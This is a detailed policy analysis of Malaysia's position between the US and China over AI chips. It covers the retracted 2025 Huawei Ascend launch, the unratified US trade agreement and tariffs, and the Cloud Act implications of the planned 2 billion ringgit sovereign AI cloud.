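The budget suggests that Skyvast meant chips. If the $60 million covered all the accelerators, each would cost $20,000 if there were 3,000 but only $2,500 if there were 24,000, which is far too little for a leading AI accelerator. CRN Asia's figures may be unreliable, because its yearly delivery schedule contradicts itself. With 3,000 chips, the whole system would have had about 2% as many accelerators as the cluster of up to 131,000 Nvidia GPUs that Oracle was planning in Malaysia.

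Reports about the first eight chips are hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* describes a server with eight Huawei Ascend chips, citing the Communications Ministry. Bernama reported that the server hosted the DeepSeek model, which implies that the server was working.

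Both accounts could be true. Leadyo might have bought the chips in China and brought the server to Malaysia, or Huawei might have lent it for the launch. Huawei denied only a sale, and the server did not carry its brand name. But no participant has publicly given either explanation. The machine might also have used other chips, or Teo might have launched something that was not yet installed. Nobody seems to have published an independent inspection of the server.

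Nor did anyone name the Ascend model. This matters for the legal risk, because the original 910 is not on BIS's list.

### Why Malaysia changed its position

Most commentators attribute the reversal to American pressure. Teo's office withdrew the remarks shortly after Sacks's post, which fits that explanation, and MITI then wrote about export controls, an odd subject for a purely domestic correction. Malaysia also had reason to worry about its supply of American chips. US officials had been pressing it to stop Nvidia chips from reaching China, and the Trump administration was considering new chip controls on countries it suspected of diverting chips, including Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*.

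The April announcement is perhaps better evidence. The Ministry of Digital named Ascend chips in its own press release and did not disown the agreement in the following weeks. BIS published its warning between that release and Teo's speech. The comparison is imperfect, because a memorandum attracts less attention than a launch with a deputy minister and a promise of 3,000 chips. It still suggests that the association with Huawei became a problem only when the US government took an interest.

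No outlet reported that a US official had asked Malaysia to retract anything. In his post, Sacks used the launch to argue for selling more American technology and did not demand a retraction. Malaysian officials may have seen the post, or Bloomberg's questions, and guessed how the US would react.

Tariffs gave Malaysia another reason to be careful. The United States had announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods in April, then cut it to 10% during negotiations. It was also considering a separate levy of at least 25% on all imported chips. Malaysia had sold the United States $16.2 billion of chips in 2024, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*, or about 100 times the cost of Skyvast's project. Domino Theory reported that talks covering both tariffs and chip export controls had begun on 6 May and that a Malaysian delegation was in Washington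 the week after the launch. This is strong evidence of a motive, but nobody has shown that either side raised the Skyvast project in the talks.

Teo may also have spoken ahead of government policy. MITI said that AI infrastructure for the government would have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks, which implies that this project had not. The three ministries that had dealt with the project in public had plainly not agreed on how to describe it. But Teo read from prepared remarks, and the main claim about Ascend chips matched what the Ministry of Digital and Huawei had already published. If she did speak ahead of policy, most likely her ministry had not revised the speech after the previous week's BIS warning.

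These explanations fit together fairly well, since poor coordination could explain the announcement and fear of American retaliation could explain the quick retreat. The available evidence is not enough to separate worries about chips from worries about tariffs, especially since the two governments were discussing both in the same talks.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's comment does not settle the matter, because he may not have been talking about Huawei. Domino Theory reported that he had stepped in to say that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" in the technology rivalry between the United States and China. It may have been referring to his speech at a forum on 27 May, where he called for a "fiercely independent" ASEAN, the regional association of South-east Asian states. Gordon (2025), in *Malaysia’s Anwar Ibrahim calls for a ‘fiercely independent ASEAN’*, connected that call with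 protecting the region's interests.

### What became of Skyvast's project

There appears to be no public news of Skyvast after May 2025. As of early December 2026, no report confirms that the company installed the 3,000 chips, replaced them with another make or dropped the plan. It was already unclear whether the project would go ahead when *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) covered the reversal on 22 May.

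The full deployment probably did not happen on schedule. A system of 3,000 accelerators with public customers and a national distributor would likely have attracted attention, and Skyvast had strong commercial reasons to advertise it. The lack of public reports doesn't prove that Skyvast gave up, because a private company could run a few servers without being noticed.

### Differences from the 2026 evaluation

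In 2025, Skyvast or one of its partners would have bought the Huawei system, apparently with private money. The sovereign AI cloud is a government project with a budget about three times the cost of Skyvast's plan.

Skyvast planned to split its computing capacity equally between public and private customers, so start-ups and universities would have shared the system with government agencies. The 2026 project is meant to hold military and intelligence data, so the choice of chip maker matters more for security.

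MITI could disown the Skyvast project because a private company owned it. The government could not credibly disown a system in its own budget, and under the standard MITI set in May 2025, that system would need legal checks before going ahead.

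## Malaysia's dealings with Washington and Beijing, June 2025 to mid-2026

The main chip dispute between Malaysia and the United States in 2025 was over Nvidia processors. US officials were worried that companies were moving them through Malaysia to China, and this concerned them more than Huawei did. Over the following year Malaysia tightened its rules on American chips and signed a trade agreement with strong language on export controls. But it did not ratify the agreement, and it let its phone companies keep buying from Huawei.

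### Nvidia chips and the permit rule of July 2025

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Fortune reported that Washington wanted to be sure servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul set up a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo. The request followed a case in Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use their servers, in deals worth about $390 million. Singapore's government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that it did not know where they ended up.

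In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home, without moving any chips. MITI said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It also said that Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

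MITI changed the first of those positions less than a month later. Its *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), dated 14 July, announced that, with immediate effect, anyone exporting such chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country needed a Strategic Trade Permit.

The legal basis was Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Anyone shipping an unlisted item must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse it or use it for a restricted activity.

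MITI announced that all exports of these chips needed a permit, but the provision it relied on, Section 12, applies only when the exporter has grounds for suspicion, according to MITI's own description. An exporter who honestly trusted the buyer could argue that there was nothing to notify. MITI may have meant the announcement to put every exporter on notice, much as BIS had done with Ascend chips two months earlier. It also said it was considering adding the chips to the strategic list, which would require a permit whether or not the exporter was suspicious.

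The rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It would not have stopped the engineers with the hard drives, since the chips they planned to use stayed in Malaysia. It also does not affect buying Ascend chips, which Malaysia would import from China.

Malaysia also used the rule in its tariff negotiations. In August, Zafrul said the tighter chip controls were part of the talks with Washington on economic and national security, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*.

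The rule earned Malaysia some credit in Congress but did not end American suspicion. On 30 October Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip smuggling through Malaysia, which he called "a high-risk transshipment point". Cotton acknowledged that Malaysian officials had begun a crackdown, and mostly proposed ways to help them. He suggested that the Commerce Department advise Malaysia on screening the owners of new data centre companies for links to the Chinese Communist Party, and work with chip makers on software that makes diversion harder. He also suggested that the two countries speed chips with such features through customs. Cotton hoped that Malaysia's data centres would run on American technology, but did not mention Huawei.

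### What the trade agreement says

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States kept its 19% tariff on Malaysian goods but exempted 1,711 products, according to *Malaysia-US Trade Deal* (Wong, 2025). In return, Malaysia agreed to lower many of its duties and made commitments on digital trade, labour and security.

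The main articles of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) do not mention Huawei, China or AI chips. The agreement has one explicit limit on purchases from unnamed countries: Malaysia may not buy nuclear reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries" unless it has no alternative on comparable terms. There is no similar ban for computing equipment, so any obstacle to buying from Huawei has to come from more general clauses.

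The second paragraph of Article 5.2 is the clause that best fits Huawei. Malaysia would cooperate with the United States "with a view to restricting transactions of its nationals" with companies on the US Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. The word "transactions" covers purchases from Huawei as well as sales to it, so Malaysia agreed to work towards restrictions broader than those of the list itself. However, Malaysia committed only to cooperate, within Malaysian law and with no deadline. "Nationals" probably includes Telekom Malaysia but may not include a ministry.

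The first paragraph of the same article is more strongly worded. Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and make sure its companies did not "backfill" them, which means selling restricted customers what American companies cannot. Buying from Huawei is not backfilling, but General Prohibition 10 is part of the US export control regulations, so Washington could argue that a government aligned with them cannot buy chips covered by the 2025 warning. Malaysia could answer that it promised to regulate trade through its own procedures, and that BIS has only presumed that the chips involve an export control violation. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text does not settle the dispute.

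Article 5.1 could become important if Washington restricted imports of Chinese AI chips for security reasons. After receiving notice of such a measure, Malaysia "shall" adopt one with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Malaysia's measure has to address a "shared" concern, so its best argument for declining would be that it does not share Washington's.

The Malaysian government interpreted these provisions narrowly. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) said that Article 5.1 did not oblige Malaysia to follow US sanctions and that the two sides would always talk first. It said that Article 5.2 "merely" provided for cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law. This fairly describes the Entity List paragraph, but MITI left out the promise to align with all US export controls, which was the part critics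 objected to.

Malaysia also promised to use only communications suppliers that do not compromise the security or intellectual property of its infrastructure, and to consult the United States about which suppliers do. Washington would almost certainly name Huawei. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy minister who had launched the Skyvast project in May, said that Malaysia was obliged only to consult and that the agreement gave no party a veto, according to Bernama. The clause may not cover a government AI cloud, since Wong's examples are all communications networks (5G and 6G, satellites and undersea cables).

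Under Article 6.2, state-owned or state-controlled companies must buy on commercial grounds and must not discriminate against American goods. If this applies to Telekom Malaysia, the company could choose Ascend because it was cheaper or better suited to the job, but an instruction from ministers to buy Chinese would be open to challenge. A list of planned purchases reproduced by the World Trade Institute includes about $119 million of American products and services for Telekom Malaysia, which the company could buy while also signing a contract with Huawei.

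Together, these clauses would have given Washington several grounds for complaint about a Huawei purchase, but would not have clearly prohibited one. They also gave Malaysia an incentive to cooperate on security, because the United States "may" take such cooperation into account when administering its export controls, which could have meant easier access to Nvidia chips.

### Signed but not in force

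None of these commitments became binding. Under Article 7.2, the agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. The US trade representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), prematurely called the agreement "legally binding" on the day it was signed.

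Malaysia did not rush to ratify the agreement. It was unpopular at home, and even Zafrul acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. In January 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia first had to define terms such as sovereignty and national interest. Johari said in The Star's *ART trade deal still under review* (2026) that earlier discussions had focused on economics and left these terms vague.

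On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose broad tariffs. Trump had imposed the 19% rate under that law. He replaced that rate with a temporary 10% tariff on goods from all countries, so Malaysia now faced the same rate as countries that had made no concessions. In March Johari said of the agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026)).

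This statement was more political than legal, since neither government had given written notice of termination (RANE, *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void*, 2026). Griffith University argues that the ruling removed the legal basis for the whole agreement, but that is true only of the tariff rate, which was most of what Malaysia got from the deal. The clauses on export controls and suppliers did not depend on the emergency powers law, and the court did not rule on them.

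Johari later treated ratification of the agreement as still possible. In a written reply to parliament on 14 July, he promised a comprehensive review and meetings with MPs before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The US State Department was still citing the agreement in September, and in November Johari was still insisting that Washington honour the 19% rate. He argued that Malaysia had signed earlier than most countries and should not lose the advantage, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

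In mid-2026, Malaysia had signed the agreement but had no enforceable duty under it to avoid Huawei. Governments that sign a treaty are generally expected not to defeat its purpose before ratifying it, but one computing contract would hardly defeat the purpose of an agreement mostly about tariffs.

### The economic stakes

The United States has changed its general tariff on Malaysian goods several times, and not always because of anything Malaysia did:

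| Period | General tariff | US legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24% announced, then 10% during talks | Emergency powers law |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 19%, with exemptions | Emergency powers law |
| February to July 2026 | 10% | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a temporary power |
| From 24 July 2026 | 10% | Section 301 of the same act, over forced labour |

Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, according to MITI. If a tariff applied to all of them, each percentage point would come to about 2 billion ringgit a year, the entire budget of the sovereign AI cloud. Exemptions lower the real figure, and American importers bear part of the cost. Even so, a small change in the tariff rate could easily matter more to Malaysia than any saving on chips.

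Tariffs on semiconductors are a separate risk. Semiconductors made up 56.2 billion ringgit of those exports, so a 25% tariff would come to about 14 billion ringgit a year. In October 2025 Trump was considering tariffs of up to 300% on chips, according to Bloomberg's *Anwar Says Chip Tariff Not an Issue for Now After Trump Meet* (2025). After meeting Trump, Anwar said the two countries would deal with the subject "at the appropriate time", and Malaysia got no lasting protection from chip tariffs.

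Under the US tariff that began in July 2026, the 60 affected economies faced rates from 10% to 12.5% (Xinhua, *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM*, 2026). Malaysia's 10% rate gave it a slight advantage, but that rate depends on promised reforms on forced labour, and a separate US investigation into industrial overcapacity could bring higher tariffs (Yusof, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, 2026). Malaysia planned to negotiate into early 2027 to keep the total US tariff at or below 19% (Winarno, *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus*, 2026). These talks therefore give US officials an obvious opportunity to raise Huawei, whether or not the trade agreement takes effect.

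American companies are also large investors in the infrastructure that Malaysia's AI plans depend on. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google announced cloud and data centre investments in Malaysia totalling roughly $17 billion. The investments are spread over many years, so the total is a poor measure of how much the companies have spent.

Malaysia trades more with China than with the United States, about 484 billion ringgit in 2024 compared with 325 billion. But it runs a trade deficit with China and a surplus with the United States. Chinese companies are also important customers of the data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a major tenant in Johor, and Zafrul said in 2024 that it planned to spend about 10 billion ringgit on an AI hub in Malaysia.

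At a Fortune forum in May 2025, Anwar called China "an important neighbor" but said the United States was Malaysia's top investor and took 60% of its electronics exports (Gordon (2025), in *Malaysia’s prime minister thinks AI may need to operate independently*). The 60% figure cannot be right, because Malaysia exported about 600 billion ringgit of electronics in 2024, three times its exports of all goods to the United States. Anwar may have meant that electronics account for 60% of Malaysia's exports to the United States.

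The United States and China could both hurt Malaysia, but the American threats were more specific. Washington was setting tariffs and deciding who could buy Nvidia chips. Beijing had threatened to punish companies that obeyed the US warning about Ascend, but there is no sign that it threatened Malaysia's trade over its choice of chips.

### Non-alignment in technology

Anwar has repeatedly offered Malaysia as "neutral territory" for Western and Chinese chip companies. Home minister Saifuddin Nasution bin Ismail explained at the same forum that Malaysia did not need to choose sides and had "chosen to work with both", which gave it access to affordable tools and more room to negotiate (Confino, 2025, *Malaysia will work with both the U.S. and China in developing AI*). He said young Malaysians could train in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen.

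China has said little against this policy, which leaves the Malaysian market open to its companies. In June 2025, when reporters asked about the engineers with the hard drives, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China required its companies to follow local laws and opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". China was more worried about the trade agreement, and in November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysian officials it had serious concerns about parts of the text.

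The policy's first practical test after the signing concerned 5G. The phone company U Mobile had chosen Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, for Malaysia's second 5G network. Wee Ka Siong, an MP and leader of the Malaysian Chinese Association party, asked whether the trade agreement would force U Mobile to drop the two suppliers. Teo told parliament on 24 November that the regulator had given U Mobile no such order and that Malaysia could choose any supplier that met local security laws and global standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No order for U Mobile to drop Huawei after US trade deal* (2025). This is probably the closest precedent for the AI cloud, though an imperfect one, because US officials had not given buyers of Huawei's 5G equipment a warning like the one about Ascend chips.

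### Balancing, poor coordination or opportunism?

Ministers describe these dealings as deliberate balancing, and there is decent evidence for that. Malaysia introduced a control that Washington badly wanted on Nvidia chips leaving the country. This did Malaysia little harm because it did not restrict Chinese companies' use of local data centres. Malaysia then declined to act against Huawei in 5G. Keyu Jin, an economist at the London School of Economics, told the Fortune forum that trade and investment with non-aligned countries had risen sharply, so the strategy may also benefit the economy.

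The early results are consistent with that. Malaysia's trade with the United States rose 10.1% in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026), and approved American investment was well ahead of Chinese investment in the first nine months of the year. Analysts had warned in 2024, in BenarNews' *Malaysia could lose Western investments over project with Chinese firm*, that working with a Chinese company could drive Western investors away. The AI boom may have hidden some losses, though, and a Huawei system for military data could provoke a stronger reaction than 5G did.

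The trade agreement is hard to explain as balancing, because a government determined to stay neutral would not normally promise to align with all of one side's export controls. Malaysia seems instead to have signed under pressure from a US tariff. It escaped the consequences by not ratifying the agreement, but this looks like luck, since it had not planned for the US Supreme Court to remove the tariff.

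Poor coordination also explains some of the record, most clearly the retraction of May 2025. Johari complained that the negotiators had left sovereignty undefined, which suggests that nobody had worked out how the agreement fitted the policy of non-alignment before Anwar signed it. Malaysia also went from calling the agreement void in March to reviewing it for ratification in July. But the same minister took both positions while American tariffs were changing, so this may have been improvisation more than disagreement between ministries. By November 2025 the ministries were at least consistent in public, with Teo and MITI both insisting that the agreement gave Washington no power over Malaysia's decisions.

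Commercial opportunism explains the companies' behavior better than the government's. U Mobile's chief technology officer said only two companies, both Chinese, had answered its 5G tender, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE*. Wee said their products were often 20% to 40% cheaper than Western ones. This matches Carrozza and Bruni's explanation of Huawei's earlier popularity in Malaysia. Telekom Malaysia's mix of Nvidia computing and Huawei cloud technology also looks like ordinary purchasing.

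The government's commercial interest and its balancing between Washington and Beijing are difficult to tell apart, because Malaysia also makes money by staying friendly with both. The two motives would be easier to distinguish if Malaysia bought a Huawei system that was slower or more expensive than an American one. The government did not have to make that kind of choice between June 2025 and mid-2026.

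## The 2 billion ringgit sovereign AI cloud, October 2025 to August 2026

Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud could force that choice, and the government committed to building the cloud quickly. On 13 September 2025 Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil told reporters that officials were studying a sovereign cloud policy because of the US Cloud Act but had not decided anything, according to Bernama's *Govt Studying Sovereign Cloud Policy To Safeguard National Data* (2025). On 2 October Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced that Malaysia would build a sovereign AI cloud. He had discussed it that morning at the National Digital Economy and 4IR Council, a policy body he chairs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt to establish sovereign AI cloud, says PM* (2025). On 10 October he allocated 2 billion ringgit to the project in his 2026 budget speech.

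Huawei and Skyvast had called their own project a "sovereign AI cloud" six months earlier. No public evidence shows that the government's plan developed from theirs.

### Who owns the project and the money

Anwar, who is also finance minister, gave the job to the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the regulator that answers to Fahmi's Ministry of Communications. Some accounts link the project to the Ministry of Digital instead. This is an understandable mistake, because the two ministries were one until December 2023, and an agency of the Ministry of Digital, MyDIGITAL Corporation, is the secretariat of the council that discussed the cloud. But MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Budget 2026* (2025) describes the agency's role in the budget's digital plans as policy coordination.

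MCMC was still speaking for the project in November 2026, when it said Malaysia would decide the design, procurement and operating arrangements, according to Astro Awani's *Malaysia, AS berhasrat jalin kerjasama sokong pembangunan Awan AI Berdaulat Malaysia*. It is fairly safe to treat MCMC as the owner. The national security council, which the Prime Minister's Office leads, probably also has a say in the choice of chips, since Bloomberg's sources expected its officials to discuss it with Washington.

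Chee reported in *Budget 2026* (2025) that MCMC was to establish the cloud "with an investment" of 2 billion ringgit. Neither MCMC nor the finance ministry appears to have published a spending schedule, so the sum could cover one year or several. It is also unclear whether the treasury is providing all of it. The Star reported in *RM5.9bil allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM* (2025) a total of 5.9 billion ringgit for AI research, development and commercial activity, but did not specify whether this included the cloud. The National AI Office, which is supposed to coordinate AI policy, got nearly 20 million ringgit, about 1% of the cloud's budget.

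The biggest unknown is how the 2 billion ringgit is split between equipment and everything else. A government cloud needs buildings, power, cooling, networks, storage and staff as well as accelerators, and the accelerators wear out or become obsolete within several years. If the money has to cover a decade of operation, it would buy far fewer chips than if it covers only the initial purchase.

### What the cloud is for

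Anwar has described the project's purpose in several ways that imply systems of quite different sizes. In October 2025 he wanted it to support government services and digital development. *Owning the future* (2025), an article from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, took a similarly broad view, describing a cloud where Malaysians could train, store and run AI models under Malaysian law. One candidate to run on it was ILMU, a language model that the conglomerate YTL built with Universiti Malaya and that could power education chatbots and translation tools.

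By April 2026 Anwar was describing a narrower scope for the cloud. He said at UCSI University in Kuala Lumpur that it was "confined to issues we consider within the scope of national security" and that Google, Microsoft and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) could still build their own, according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*. In July he said the scope also included personal data, which in principle could mean records on every resident. Bloomberg reported that the cloud's data would include military and intelligence material.

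No public specification shows whether MCMC is buying a cloud for classified work or one for all ministries and their records, or whether it has to train large models or only run finished ones. A cloud for classified work could be small and cut off from the internet, while one for all ministries would need much more capacity and many outside connections. Running intelligence analysis and school chatbots on the same machines would be unwise. Without knowing what the cloud is for and whether it has to train models, outsiders can't judge whether a slower chip such as the Ascend 910C would be good enough.

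### The tender

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Malaysia had chosen Telekom Malaysia as the project's "key operator" after a public tender. This brief mention, in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried, is the only public account of the tender. No tender notice, list of bidders, selection criteria, award date or price has surfaced. Telekom Malaysia did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. As a listed company, it would normally announce a contract of this size to the stock exchange, so the lack of an announcement fits the reports that nobody had signed one.

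It is unclear whether the tender covered chips. MCMC may have asked only for an operator and left the hardware for later, which would explain why Malaysia was still evaluating the 910C in September 2026 and discussing another tender that would let Nvidia compete more directly. Alternatively, Telekom Malaysia's winning bid may have already included Huawei hardware. In that case, a switch to Nvidia would change the terms on which the other bidders lost, and they could reasonably complain.

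Telekom Malaysia had been promoting itself for the role from the start. The day after the budget speech, its chief executive, Amar Huzaimi Md Deris, praised the plan and presented the company's existing cloud as aligned with it, according to The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt's commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025). In *Public Sector Bootcamp Challenge 2026*, a slide deck for government agencies, Telekom Malaysia calls itself the only local company on the government's panel of large cloud providers, which it says includes AWS, Microsoft and Google. If officials wanted a panel member that American courts could not easily reach, Telekom Malaysia was the obvious candidate.

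### What Telekom Malaysia already runs

The company has sold cloud services since 2011. Its first platform ran on software from the American company VMware, which it still offers. In 2021 it added Cloud Alpha Edge, which is built on OpenStack, a free software system for managing large pools of servers.

The company's slides do not name Huawei, but they support Bloomberg's report that the company's cloud uses Huawei technology. They list ModelArts, Huawei's software for building and running AI models, among the services on Cloud Alpha Edge, and Huawei's GaussDB database among planned additions. Huawei therefore supplies some of the software ministries would use, which gives it a larger role than a company that only sells chips.

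Cloud Alpha Edge has handled heavy public demand. Telekom Malaysia's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* describes a day when people looked up more than 4.5 million school exam results in 15 minutes, or about 5,000 a second. This is good evidence that the company can keep a busy website running, but looking up an exam result takes far less computing than running a large language model. The AI example in the slides is also modest. In it, an agency with no programming experience trains a model to tell cats from dogs.

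Telekom Malaysia's more powerful AI service, whose launch in December 2024 was covered in *TM Announces Sovereign GPU-As-A-Service Initiative* (Kamel, 2024), uses American chips. Customers rent Nvidia GPUs in the company's own data centres, according to TechNode Global. Telekom Malaysia could therefore plausibly build the sovereign AI cloud with either Huawei or Nvidia chips. Huawei's Ascend chips would probably fit more easily with the Huawei software in Cloud Alpha Edge, but the company's engineers have more publicly known experience of renting out Nvidia chips.

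Telekom Malaysia promises that data on Cloud Alpha Edge never leaves the country, that Malaysian staff manage access, and that government customers can hold their own encryption keys. These are the right safeguards, but the company goes too far in adding that the data is subject "solely to Malaysian law". A foreign court decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction over a company, and a supplier with remote access could be subject to another country's laws.

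### The IBM memorandum

On 9 July 2026 MCMC and the National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) signed a memorandum of understanding with IBM's Malaysian subsidiary, and Anwar witnessed the signing. IBM (2026) announced it as a partnership on "sovereign AI" and quantum computing. The three parties agreed to explore a national centre for quantum and AI research, to work on trusted governance and security, and to develop skills.

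The announcement does not mention the 2 billion ringgit cloud or the supply of any hardware, and "explore" is a weak commitment, so it does not show that Malaysia was moving towards an American supplier. NACSA also signed its memorandum with Huawei that month, again in front of Anwar. ChinaTechNews reported that the agreement covered the use of AI in defence networks, which sounds closer to the cloud's purpose, but it was not a purchase either. The two agreements suggest that Malaysia's security officials were willing to work with both sides.

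### Anwar's objection to the Cloud Act

Anwar cited the Cloud Act to justify the project from the beginning. In the budget speech, he told parliament that "we can no longer rely on the old ways", especially since the United States had introduced the law. In April 2026 he told university students that he did not consider the law reasonable, and asked, "how does one argue with President Trump?" Bloomberg did not name the event, but it was probably the UCSI University session on 28 April. On 27 April, Anwar had attended the launch of a Huawei AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Strengthens AI Ecosystem, Boosts Cybersecurity* (2026).

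He gave his fullest explanation on 2 July, when answering a question at a security conference. He said the act entitled American companies to all the data of any country in which they invest, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). This is wrong. The act lets US authorities demand data that a company already controls, in connection with a criminal investigation, but it gives companies no right to anyone's data. Fahmi had described it more accurately in September 2025.

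Anwar proposed a sovereign cloud for critical security and personal data only, and he accepted that its protection would have limits.

### How the Cloud Act works

Congress passed the act because of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 US investigators served the company with a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018 Congress changed the law so that a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored.

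Investigators still need the same kind of legal order as they would for data at home. For the contents of emails or files, this is normally a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the material contains evidence of a crime. For some other records, such as account details, investigators can use a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof.

The order goes to a company that provides communication, storage or computing services and is subject to US jurisdiction. American cloud companies qualify, and foreign ones can if they do enough business in the United States. Selling chips that customers use to process data does not by itself make a company such a provider.

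The meaning of control is less clear, because Congress did not define it. In other disputes over evidence, US courts usually ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material on request, and some also ask whether it could obtain the material in practice. An American parent company would usually meet both tests for data held by a subsidiary it owns. Running the sovereign AI cloud through a Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon would therefore offer little protection.

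Encryption offers more protection because the act does not require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data. A provider without the keys can hand over only encrypted files.

A provider can contest an order, but Malaysia would be in a weak position:

- The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order on ordinary grounds, for example because it is too broad.
- The act also created a special objection for cases where disclosure might break a foreign country's law and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. The provider has 14 days to raise it. However, it is available only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with Washington under the act. Britain and Australia have one, but Malaysia does not appear to.
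- Without an agreement, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh Malaysia's interests, including its secrecy laws, against those of the United States. Judges have a lot of discretion here, and US courts have often ordered companies to produce evidence despite a conflict with foreign law.

The Malaysian government might not hear about the order in time to object, because prosecutors can ask a judge to forbid the provider from telling its customer.

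Malaysia has some reason to take the possibility seriously. From 2016, the US Justice Department pursued more than $1 billion in assets that it traced to 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund at the center of a scandal involving the then prime minister. Another American criminal investigation could plausibly lead to Malaysian government files.

For military and intelligence material, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is probably a bigger concern than the Cloud Act. American spy agencies would not normally use a criminal warrant to get a foreign army's secrets. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets them make American service providers help with surveillance of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. Like the Cloud Act, it depends on who provides the service, so it strengthens Anwar's case for a Malaysian operator.

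### An American company operates the cloud

Anwar's argument is strongest in this case. An American operator would be subject to US orders and would ordinarily control the data, even if the data were stored in Malaysia. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a new guide that graded seven of the largest cloud companies on how much control they give customers, and none had a way to address the act.

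Encryption keys held by the customer would protect data less in AI processing than in storage. A ministry can keep its archive encrypted, but the chips generally need a readable version of a document to summarise it. Some newer processors can keep data in a sealed area that the operator cannot inspect, but the ministry then has to trust the company that designed that area, which is usually the chip maker.

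An American operator could also withdraw the service, perhaps on orders from Washington. ISIS Malaysia cited American technology firms that reportedly reconsidered serving the International Criminal Court after threats of US sanctions. A stronger example followed in mid-2026, when the Trump administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the episode hurt the administration's effort to export American AI. *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (ARY News, 2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats in July to play down talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

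### Telekom Malaysia operates it on Nvidia chips

Having Telekom Malaysia as operator removes most of the Cloud Act problem, because Nvidia would not control the data. US investigators could still ask the Malaysian authorities for help in the usual way, but Malaysia could refuse. A US court might claim jurisdiction over Telekom Malaysia itself if the company did enough business in the United States, but would struggle to enforce an order against data, staff and machines in Malaysia.

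The arrangement has to be genuine. If Telekom Malaysia hired an American company to manage the system remotely, or sent it diagnostic files containing government data, that company could have data to hand over. MCMC seems to understand the legal test. According to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026), it stated in November 2026 that the infrastructure and data would remain in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control", which is almost exactly the wording of the American statute.

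Malaysia would still depend on Nvidia for replacement chips and software updates, which the US government could restrict. Restrictions could leave the cloud outdated or short of capacity, but they would not give a US court access to the data. Chips already in Malaysia would normally keep running, and Telekom Malaysia could use openly available AI models that nobody can switch off remotely.

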